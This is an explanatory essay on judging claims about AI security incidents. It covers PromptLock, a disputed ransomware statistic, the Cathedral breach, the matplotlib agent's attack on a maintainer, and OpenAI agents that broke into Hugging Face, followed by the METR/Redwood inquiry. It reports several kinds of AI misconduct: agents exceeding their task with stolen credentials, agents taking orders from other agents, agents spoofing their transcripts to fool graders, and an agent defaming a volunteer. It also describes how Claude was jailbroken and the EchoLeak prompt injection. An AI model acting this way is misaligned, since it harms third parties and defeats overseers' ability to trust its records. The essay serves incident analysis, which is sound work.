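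The lesson grew as others repeated it. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open security tools while the White House was reportedly considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Nvidia cited the incident as proof that defenders need models they can run themselves. Perrigo also wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open model. But in the disclosure, Hugging Face credits the detection to its existing monitoring system, whose model it doesn't name, and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. The difference matters to a government weighing a ban, because being unable to detect an attack is much worse for a company than having to analyse it more slowly.

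### ESET and the "first AI-powered ransomware"

Security firms see attacks on many customers and can analyze malicious software, which most victims can't. But they sell protection against the threats they describe, and a firm that is first to name a new threat gets free publicity.

Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. On August 27, 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program sent prepared prompts to a freely available language model, which wrote parts of the attack while the program ran. ESET considered it a proof of concept, meaning something built to show that an idea works, but called the threat it represented "very real".

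ESET had a piece of software but no victim. A New York University (NYU) spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* said that the program came from a university experiment called Ransomware 3.0. Someone had uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a site for analysing suspicious files, and ESET had mistaken it for real ransomware. After the researchers contacted ESET, it added a note to its article on September 3, acknowledging that the prototype closely resembled PromptLock. ESET maintained that "our findings remain valid" because the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

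ESET correctly described how PromptLock worked and suspected from the start that it was a prototype. But it couldn't tell from the code who had written the program, and the word "ransomware" led people to imagine criminals and victims. Tom's Hardware wrote that ESET claimed to have found the program "in the wild", the security industry's term for real use. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, noted that the program had caused no actual harm. PromptLock wasn't an attack, and it wasn't a publicity stunt either, since nobody built it to deceive the public. ESET could have prevented most of the confusion by adding "with no known victims" to its headline.

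NYU had its own interest in the story. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of its mistake two days after the announcement, although ESET's note came a week after its press release. *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, also from NYU Tandon, keeps the flattering part of the label in its title. In it, lead researcher Md Raz explained that the prototype would not work outside a laboratory and warned that real attackers were probably developing something similar.

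ESET was wrong about one sample, but dismissing the whole warning for that reason would have been a mistake. Google's analysts later found criminals using malware that calls on language models while it runs, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells an AI system for measuring cyber risk. The paper advised companies to use AI to manage that risk. The figure was still spreading in September, when Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks and that this statistic "isn't theoretical".

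A reader could have checked the figure by simple addition. Siegel and colleagues list eight criminal groups that they describe as using AI, with the number of attacks by each. The numbers add up to exactly 2,272, which is 80.83% of the 2,811 attacks in the sample. The researchers had therefore decided which groups used AI and then counted every attack by those groups as AI-driven. If a group had used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, all its attacks would have counted.

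The evidence that the groups used AI at all was also thin. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, found that the US government advisories cited in the paper never mention AI, and that the paper does not define "AI-enabled". For Akira, which accounts for 314 of the attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the period studied. Funksec, which carried out 74 attacks, or less than 3% of the total, is the only group for which the cited source's title describes AI use that had already happened. Nobody had measured the real share of attacks that used AI, so it may have been higher or lower than 3%.

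Security researchers noticed the paper in October. Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported. He pointed out that it described Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years, as AI-driven. MIT took the paper down by October 31 and posted a note that it was "being updated". Techzine reported that the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that criminals are using AI more in ransomware attacks, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies can prepare. These points may all be true, but they are much weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

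The critics' evidence has limits too. Gooding quotes Beaumont saying he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and other investigators agreed. But an investigator who finds that criminals got in with a stolen password often can't tell whether AI wrote the email that tricked an employee into revealing it. Gooding also cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, which said criminals were using AI to write such emails and imitate voices, but that AI-driven malware was still a laboratory demonstration. The investigators' experience is therefore good evidence against AI running whole ransomware attacks in 2025, but weak evidence against AI helping with parts of them.

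Gooding wrote for Socket, which sells security software, so her rebuttal also came from an interested party. That matters less here, because anyone can search the advisories for mentions of AI. She also mentions a survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The survey measured how worried people were, and if a vendor's claims caused that worry, citing it as support for those claims is circular.

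### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, reported that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral, which was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) both put the most striking detail, the claimed 12 hours, in their headlines. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, gives both companies' accounts.

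| Point | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| Route | Flaws in business software that many companies use | The same, and the software stayed off until its suppliers confirmed a fix |
| What the agents reached | Meeting notes, salaries, job offers and internal chats about advanced models | Limited parts of the sales, personnel and IT systems, but no model weights, AI code or customers' conversations with its models |
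| Detection | Cathedral reported the intrusion to Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged some of the activity, and it cut off access that day |
| Conduct | Cathedral kept its access to data to an absolute minimum | Cathedral broke some of the program's rules and did not disclose everything it had done |
| Importance | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

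Most of these statements are compatible. The 12 hours and the several days can both be accurate if Cathedral began counting when its agents turned to the business software. Someone who read only the headline would probably think Anthropic's defences lasted half a day, but by Anthropic's account its own software withstood several days of attacks and a supplier's did not. It also matters whether the agents or Cathedral's staff decided to change targets.

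The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the software company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. According to 凤凰网, Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said outside software connected to company systems is a risk everywhere and hard to manage, but thought Anthropic could have handled it better. His review supports Cathedral's claims that the flaw existed and that Anthropic's supplier management was weak, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules.

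The intrusion itself deserves a 1 on the Admiralty scale, because both sides confirm it despite their opposing interests. The claim that it endangers national security rates perhaps a 4. Cathedral sells protection to the government and benefits if officials are worried, and the systems holding the models, which would matter most to national security, were apparently untouched. Anthropic's assurance that they were untouched is a 2 at best, since Anthropic has the most to lose. An outside review of its logs or a statement from the federal officials it says it informed could raise that rating.

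Victims tend to minimise the damage, but their temptation to exaggerate the attacker depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic, the victim here, minimised the damage but didn't exaggerate the attacker. It would have gained nothing by making a small startup sound formidable, especially one that was marketing its abilities at Anthropic's expense.

### Campaigners and safety researchers

People who campaign about the dangers of AI usually believe what they say, so they are less likely to make things up, but they may still choose the evidence that best supports their case. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems and briefs decision-makers about it, has been unusually open about how it chooses its evidence.

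A critic suggested that Palisade keeps altering an experiment until the result looks scary, then publishes it. A Palisade employee replied that this was close but missed an important difference. The employee said the group looks for behavior that current models can produce, that illustrates a step in its argument about how AI could take over, and that affects non-experts emotionally without misleading them. The employee added that Palisade would publish a surprising result even if it undercut the group's message.

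In one Palisade briefing, staff ask the audience to think about a simple cipher, then let them watch an AI model work through it. An earlier version used a graduate-level mathematics problem, but it made less of an impression because nobody in the room could follow the solution. Palisade chose the cipher for its effect on people, which isn't dishonest, since the model really does solve it. But the audience's stronger reaction doesn't make the cipher better evidence than the mathematics.

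The employee also made two admissions that an assessor should value because they weaken Palisade's case. The first was that its experiments on AI models that resist being shut down don't really demonstrate instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The experiments grew out of a memo asking for demonstrations of this idea. The second admission was that most of Palisade's results would not change its own views. If it found that today's models can't effectively copy themselves to other computers, it would still expect some later model to do so. An assessor should therefore read the experiment itself rather than infer its result from Palisade's continued alarm.

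A demonstration shows less when a group has picked it from many attempts. Suppose a group tries 40 set-ups, and a model has a 5% chance of behaving alarmingly in each. The chance of at least one alarming result is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the group publishes only that result, readers learn almost nothing about how common the behavior is unless they also know about the other 39 attempts. The published result is still strong evidence against the claim that no AI would ever behave that way.

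Sceptics also select their examples. Someone who collects cases of chatbots failing at arithmetic can always find another, so the collection would look much the same whether such failures were common or rare.

### Questions for an interested witness

Almost everyone who reports an AI incident has an interest in it, so an assessor who ignored interested witnesses would have very few left. It is more useful to ask them questions whose answers someone else could check:

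1. **What did you see yourself, and what did you infer?** A good witness can point to the log entry or file behind each claim.
2. **What did you know about the culprit when you first described the event?** Ask for the earliest dated version, and compare it with the current one.
3. **What did you count, and what would you have left out?** If the witness can't describe a case that would not have counted, the total means little.
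4. **When did you start the clock, and what had you already tried?** Ask for the failed attempts as well as the successful one.
5. **Was anyone harmed?** "Not yet" is a respectable answer, but it belongs in the headline.
6. **Who else has the records, and are they free to contradict you?** A customer bound by a confidentiality agreement is not much of a check.
7. **What are you selling, requesting or campaigning for?** Ask whether the same evidence would support a different product or policy equally well.

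These questions also help with second-hand claims. In a software company's blog post, *AI-Powered Cybersecurity and the Offence-Defence Arms Race*, Wondrasek (2026) describes JADEPUFFER as "the first fully autonomous ransomware agent" and credits the security firm Sysdig with documenting it. ESET had announced a "first" a year earlier, and both claims can be true only because "fully autonomous" means more than "AI-powered". Before repeating the JADEPUFFER claim, a reader should find out from Sysdig whether there was a real victim and how the firm established that nobody was directing the agent.

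## Establishing whether an AI did it, and how far people directed it

"The AI did it" combines several claims, and no single record can support all of them. An assessor can divide attribution into four questions:

1. Which computers and accounts carried out the actions?
2. Was software or a person deciding what to do next?
3. If it was an AI, which model was it?
4. What had people told the system to do, and what had they allowed?

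The answers usually come from different people's records, so a first report that answers all four questions with equal confidence probably contains some guesses.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Logs record the network address, account and credential behind each action, but an intruder can use someone else's. OpenAI's agents worked from a Modal customer's application and logged in with other people's credentials, so an assessor who stopped at the first address or account name would have blamed someone uninvolved. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent chose a particular stolen credential because the account looked well established. The name of the test also caused confusion. According to Dubach, Hugging Face corrected its account of the incident on July 30 to clarify the role of third parties, and the summary that Schneier quotes now states that ExploitGym's maintainers had no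 part in running OpenAI's evaluation.

Investigators usually look at speed and volume to decide whether software was in control. Hugging Face described thousands of actions spread across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". Speed like this rules out a person typing each command, but it doesn't show that an AI was making decisions, because a simple password-guessing script can be faster than any agent. The intruder's response to surprises is better evidence. Willison (2026), in notes on Hugging Face's timeline, describes how the agents got around a problem with the network's address lookup by altering the software they were using so that it supplied the address itself. A script could do that only if its author had foreseen the problem. A skilled person could do it too, but not at the same pace across thousands of attempts. Slow activity doesn't rule out an AI, since a person can carry out a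 chatbot's advice by hand and leave logs that look entirely human.

A provider can identify its own model by matching an account's requests to the times of the attack. But it can't see what the same attacker did with a competitor's model, and an open model on a private computer leaves no provider records. People also confuse the model with the framework, the software that passes instructions to a model and carries out its commands. One framework can run many models. In July, Hugging Face thought the framework looked like a security research tool, which was close to the truth, but it couldn't identify the model from that.

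Records of what people wanted the AI to do are the hardest to get. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. The documentation includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. Public incident databases seldom contain any of this, because reporting to them is voluntary and the material can be sensitive.

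An observer who can't see the system prompt can mistake the effect of a hidden instruction for something the AI did unprompted. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said, in an explanation Ezell and colleagues cite, that someone had changed the system prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. Observers can also wrongly assume that someone ordered what an AI did. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent whose changes to a user's computer left it unusable, which nobody had intended.

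An agent can also receive instructions from a stranger. Researchers testing Microsoft 365 Copilot extracted private information by sending an email containing malicious instructions, which the agent read. An assessor should therefore ask for everything the agent read, not only the prompts its user typed.

### The match of July 20

Hugging Face blamed an AI agent in its July 16 disclosure but named no model. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert at OpenAI pointed to unexpected behavior by its own agents, but nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face.

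OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the agents to the break-in on July 20. OpenAI's investigators had traced the agents' activity to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping files. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so the investigators contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's internal server for software packages.

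This exchange is much stronger evidence than a joint statement would have been. Two companies can agree on a joint statement even if one is only taking the other's word for what happened. On July 20, each company had details it had recorded before it knew what the other had found. Police keep a detail of a crime out of the newspapers for the same reason, so that they can test a confession against it. Hugging Face had replaced the two credentials before OpenAI asked, so it can't have replaced them to fit OpenAI's story.

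The strength of a match as evidence depends on which other explanations it rules out. Credentials are long strings of characters, so two investigations would not find the same ones by accident, but another thief might have had them. One of OpenAI's agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anybody could have taken them, and OpenAI does not specify in its technical report whether the two matching credentials were among these. OpenAI was suitably cautious, concluding from the match only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident.

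The storage account and the server name make coincidence much less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an unconnected thief had a 1 in 10 chance of holding the same two credentials, a 1 in 100 chance of using the same storage account and a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the name of OpenAI's server behind. If these were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 100,000. They aren't fully independent, because files in the storage account were publicly accessible. A stranger who found them could have taken the credentials from there, and perhaps the server name too. The chance that an unconnected thief would match on all three is therefore higher than 1 in 100,000, though still small.

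The transcripts later made that explanation untenable. In them, Wijk and colleagues could follow OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems and see what happened when Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. One agent noticed that a credential had stopped working and told the others on the message board. Another assumed a service it had been using was overloaded and decided to wait. A stranger using borrowed credentials would not explain why OpenAI's agents ran into Hugging Face's countermeasures.

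The public knows about the July 20 exchange mainly from OpenAI, which described it in the conference talk that Willison summarised and in its technical report. But Hugging Face took part in the exchange and could contradict a false account.

### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case with no such match. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a hacking group using its Claude model to spy on businesses and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. The hackers tried to break into roughly 30 targets and succeeded with a handful. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was working for the Chinese state.

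The best-known figure is that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work. People chose the targets and built the framework. They also decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In its public summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by splitting the attack into tasks that looked innocent and telling it that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests.

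The 80–90% figure is Claude's share of the work, which is different from autonomy, its share of the decisions. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the low ends of these ranges go together, and the high ends do too, people contributed only about 3–5% of the total time. Yet they made all of the critical decisions. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the effort, but doesn't explain how it measured effort. These figures could all be accurate for the same campaign, so a headline calling it "90% autonomous" would be misleading.

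Anthropic inferred Claude's role largely from the pace of requests, which it says "proves" that the model was working autonomously and not just answering a person's questions. Its public summary originally gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. At three per second, 3,000 requests take about 17 minutes, compared with about a second at the original rate. Both rates are too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script could manage either. A better argument is that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which fits a model sorting through stolen files better than one explaining things to a reader.

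Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. The company said it could see only the group's use of Claude. Its records would not include anything the hackers did by hand or with other software, so the true human share of the campaign could be larger than 10–20%.

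Anthropic's 13-page report gave outsiders little to check. It names none of the victims and contains no prompts, network addresses or samples of malicious code that other defenders could look for in their own systems. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that respected experts were urging defenders to prepare for more such attacks, but that experts also had questions about the claims. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security researchers, including Dan Tentler, were sceptical of the 80-90% figure. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding details, such as protecting the victims, but without those details nobody outside the company could compare its records with a second set, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

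MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, has an entry on the campaign, but it follows Anthropic's account so closely that it is probably a restatement rather than independent confirmation. The entry describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which is weaker than saying that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

On the Admiralty scale, the claim that Claude did a large part of the hacking deserves a B2, because Anthropic has the records and was admitting that attackers had got past its safeguards. The 80–90% figure is a B6, because nobody can judge it without knowing what it is a percentage of. The claim of state sponsorship is a B3, because it is plausible but Anthropic published no evidence for it. If a victim released logs that matched the dates and accounts in Anthropic's records, the grade for the first claim would rise to B1.

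### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib is a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and volunteers called maintainers review proposed changes to it. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it because a policy required a human contributor, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for prejudice.

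Willison (2026) concluded at the time that the account was an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular framework. One clue was the row of crabs, shrimps and lobsters on its profile, which fitted the framework's name. This is weak evidence, because anyone can put those symbols on a profile.

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, wrote that an agent "of unknown ownership" had "autonomously" published the attack to shame him into accepting its code. He knew firsthand that the post existed and that it appeared after he rejected the code. But he couldn't have known that nobody had asked for it, because he didn't know who owned the agent. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a copy of a later post by Shambaugh, and the title of the associated entry is more careful, describing what the agent "Allegedly" did.

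The person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine, gave it its own accounts and switched between models from several companies. The Decoder also reports that he said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared, and that he apologised to Shambaugh.

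This account rates F3 on the Admiralty scale. The operator benefits from claiming he didn't know about the post, since that makes him look careless instead of malicious. Apologizing does him little harm while nobody knows his name. He could have written the post himself, asked the agent to write it, or learned of it afterwards as he says. To tell which, an assessor would want his messages to the agent, its standing instructions and its activity log. Because he switched between models, each provider would have only part of the record, and the assessor would have to match the time of the post to the model then in use.

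The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, objected to a Wall Street Journal article about the case of an AI that "bullied" an engineer. It saw the article, which ran with a large photograph of Anthropic's chief executive, as evidence of a public relations campaign by the company. It also argued that evidence of autonomy tends to disappear once researchers disclose exactly what they told the system to do.

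The group asked excellent questions about whether the agent had created its own account and blog, whether a person had set conditions for posting, and whether anyone had told it to react angrily. But it also assumed that a laboratory had probably set up the episode, and asked whether Shambaugh was "part of the experiment". In fact the agent had sent its code to a real project, where Shambaugh was doing his usual volunteer work, and an anonymous person has said he was running the agent.

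The broader argument about disclosure is right about Grok, whose strange behavior had a simple explanation in its system prompt, but wrong about the Hugging Face attack. There, the instructions set limits that the agents ignored, which made the agents look more autonomous. In the matplotlib case, the effect of disclosure depends on what the operator told the agent. If he told it to attack anyone who rejected its code, the decision was his. If he told it only to improve scientific software and write about its work, the agent chose to attack Shambaugh. If he gave it a general instruction not to back down, the operator and the agent each account for part of the result.

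Whether this counts as bullying depends partly on whether the word requires an intention to hurt. An assessor needn't decide that, and can simply record that an account run by software published a personal attack on a named volunteer, and that how far a person directed it rests on the operator's word. Some of the press coverage also contained AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's article.

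### Can a system told to hack "go rogue"?

Critics of OpenAI's wording thought talk of rogue models excused the company. A related objection is that the agents can't have gone rogue, since OpenAI had told them to hack. To test this objection, an assessor should distinguish between the task people assigned, the means they permitted and the target the system chose.

In one example from OpenAI's training records, an agent completed its assigned task by hacking, which nobody had asked it to do. OpenAI told the agent to publish a post on a mock social media site and make its "updated" time read a certain way. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted rights over the computer, used them to give itself full control, and changed the time.

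In the ExploitGym test, the task itself was hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly required each agent to attack its target program through one specified weakness and stated that any other method would fail. The objection is therefore right that people asked for hacking in general. They had also reduced the safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence that a model doing office work would start breaking into companies. But the objection doesn't cover Hugging Face, which was neither the assigned target nor a permitted route to it. In its August summary, OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

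The agents' reasoning suggests that they understood their limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, although they looked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another realised that a key would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but kept using stolen credentials.

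Some agents asked one another for permission. When one thought of emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, it first asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. The objecting agent used the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and devised the first way in.

Agents also took orders from other agents. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labor among their apparent reasons. An assessor who read only one of those transcripts might conclude that a person had told the agent to attack Hugging Face, when the order came from another agent. The assessor should trace each instruction back until it reaches a person. In this case, that leads to the instructions for the test, which didn't authorise the attack.

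People can influence an agent without instructing it, and OpenAI did so in at least three ways. First, it set tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Second, during training OpenAI had rewarded the kind of behavior it later regretted, including the agent's trick with the post's time, and its researchers found that such probing became more common during one training run. Third, it ran the test without the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its coding product. When OpenAI added these in preliminary experiments after the incident, attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the earlier rate. If OpenAI's own measurement is roughly right, people had a great deal of control over how likely the agents were to stray, even though nobody told the agents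 to attack Hugging Face.

The same three distinctions separate the cases above:

| Case | Task people assigned | Means people permitted | Who chose the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break into a test program and retrieve a flag | One specified weakness | The agents |
| Espionage campaign | Break into organisations and collect their data | Broad, with people approving the main steps | People |
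| Matplotlib | Contribute code to open-source projects | Use of the agent's own accounts | The agent, if the operator is telling the truth |

Hugging Face, Anthropic and Shambaugh all used the word "autonomous" or "autonomously", although the people involved had made very different choices. "Rogue" is no more precise. An assessor can instead state which limit the system crossed. For example, OpenAI's agents were told to break into one program by a particular route, but they also broke into another company by several other routes.

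## Getting an independent check, and judging how independent it is

Most of what the public knows about the instructions OpenAI's agents received, and about their reasoning when they ignored those instructions, comes from records OpenAI holds. To test a vendor's account, outsiders have to examine such records and publish the results. The value of the check depends on what the outsiders could see, who selected that material, and who could change their report.

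### What outsiders need

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of AI incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. The researchers would establish what the model did and under what conditions, whether it deceived people or colluded with copies of itself, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the company's planned fix would work.

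METR says researchers would need complete transcripts of the incident, or the environments the agents worked in. If the company picks the transcripts, it can leave out the worst ones. Researchers would also need to run the models themselves. In the Hugging Face case, they could then have given an agent a solvable exercise to see whether it still looked for a way to cheat. Staff interviews can reveal things nobody logged, such as why someone dismissed an alert. METR also wants researchers to be able to use AI to search the training data for earlier cases of the same behavior. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablation experiments, which remove part of the training data to see how the behavior changes.

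According to METR's list of publications, the proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings. Freedom to publish is as important as access, because if a company can block a report, readers can't tell whether the lack of one means the investigators found nothing.

Ezell and colleagues reach a similar list by starting from the causes of an agent's failure, which they divide into three kinds: flaws in how people built the system, problems in the task or surroundings, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Each kind leaves traces in different records. An investigator needs the system's documentation and a log of recent changes to find a flaw in how it was built. To find a problem in the surroundings, the investigator needs to know which tools the agent had, their permissions, and their state before and after the incident, including details such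 as the contents of a shopping cart. The agent's written reasoning is the best guide to its errors, although models don't always write down the reasoning that produced their actions. Investigators who want to rerun the incident also need the exact model version and settings.

Their example is EchoLeak, the flaw that let a malicious email extract private information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public advisories describe what happened, but not whether the model misclassified the hidden instructions as its user's or correctly classified them as a stranger's and followed them anyway. An outsider therefore can't judge whether Microsoft's repair dealt with the right problem.

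Records may also be deleted before anyone can check them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. If nobody notices an incident for six weeks, the transcript may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping logs for longer where agents handle money or have access to users' accounts.

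Even a complete transcript may not explain why a model took an alarming action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model knowingly worked against its developer, and that researchers who have investigated such behavior further have mostly found benign explanations. Investigators therefore have a strong reason to seek access to the model as well as its records, so they can change one condition at a time and observe the result.

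METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI was one of these narrower investigations.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

The three researchers agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood, was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits to run OpenAI's models.

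OpenAI had planned only one visit. It first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more. They received the full contents of the agents' message board late on the last day. Wijk and colleagues wrote in the draft they submitted on August 1 that they could not draw confident conclusions.

They asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI took that option. During the second visit, on August 5 and 6, they found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back for August 15 and 16 and supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for the message board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. The board contained about 1.2 million entries because agents had cut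 files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. There were more than 70,000 messages and files once the pieces were reassembled.

If the researchers had published after their first visit, they would have based their account on less than a third of the activity, all of it chosen by the company under investigation. They discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

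### How they tested the records for gaps

To find out what was missing without relying on OpenAI's word, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted on the board between July 7 and 13. An AI then searched the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each one.

It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or because the agent's computing environment had reset and wiped part of the record. It could not trace the remaining message. The report's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so the researchers probably counted one message twice. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

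With a sample of 100, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 94.5% to almost 100% for the first figure and 86% to 97% for the second. Both are still far above 30%. The test could also expose a bad dataset. When the researchers tried it earlier on the smaller set of transcripts, they could find the author of only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face.

The test starts from messages on the main board, so it would miss the absence of a transcript for any agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through files on outside services, although the researchers' scans suggested that this was a small part of the total.

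OpenAI also supplied the board and the transcripts. Hiding an agent from the test would have been much harder than just leaving out its transcript, because OpenAI would also have had to remove the agent's messages from the board, and other agents' replies might still have revealed the agent.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to look up the time. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times and predicted each from its neighbors. The median error was about 12 seconds, but some estimates near the start or end of a transcript could be hours off. An assessor can rely on the order of the main events, but not on the exact minute of each action.

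### What limited the inquiry

OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts the researchers read were from July 7 or later, so they left the earlier warnings largely unchecked. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's own investigation, its planned repairs and how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI asked to add one question about whether the hacking test itself had contributed. This was reasonable, and it also gave OpenAI a chance to share the blame with the test's designers.

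OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but had agreed in advance to let the researchers describe the scope and terms of their work. A statement on the first page says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also gave feedback on emphasis and tone.

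OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that led the attack, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This ruled out the experiments that would have best explained the agents' behavior.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents had learned to make the record show one command while the computer ran another, hoping to fool the program they thought would score them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, all of them obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The researchers could not rule out better forgeries, which would be harder to spot, but they thought that if more ambitious ones had succeeded, some cruder attempts at the same thing would probably have turned up too.

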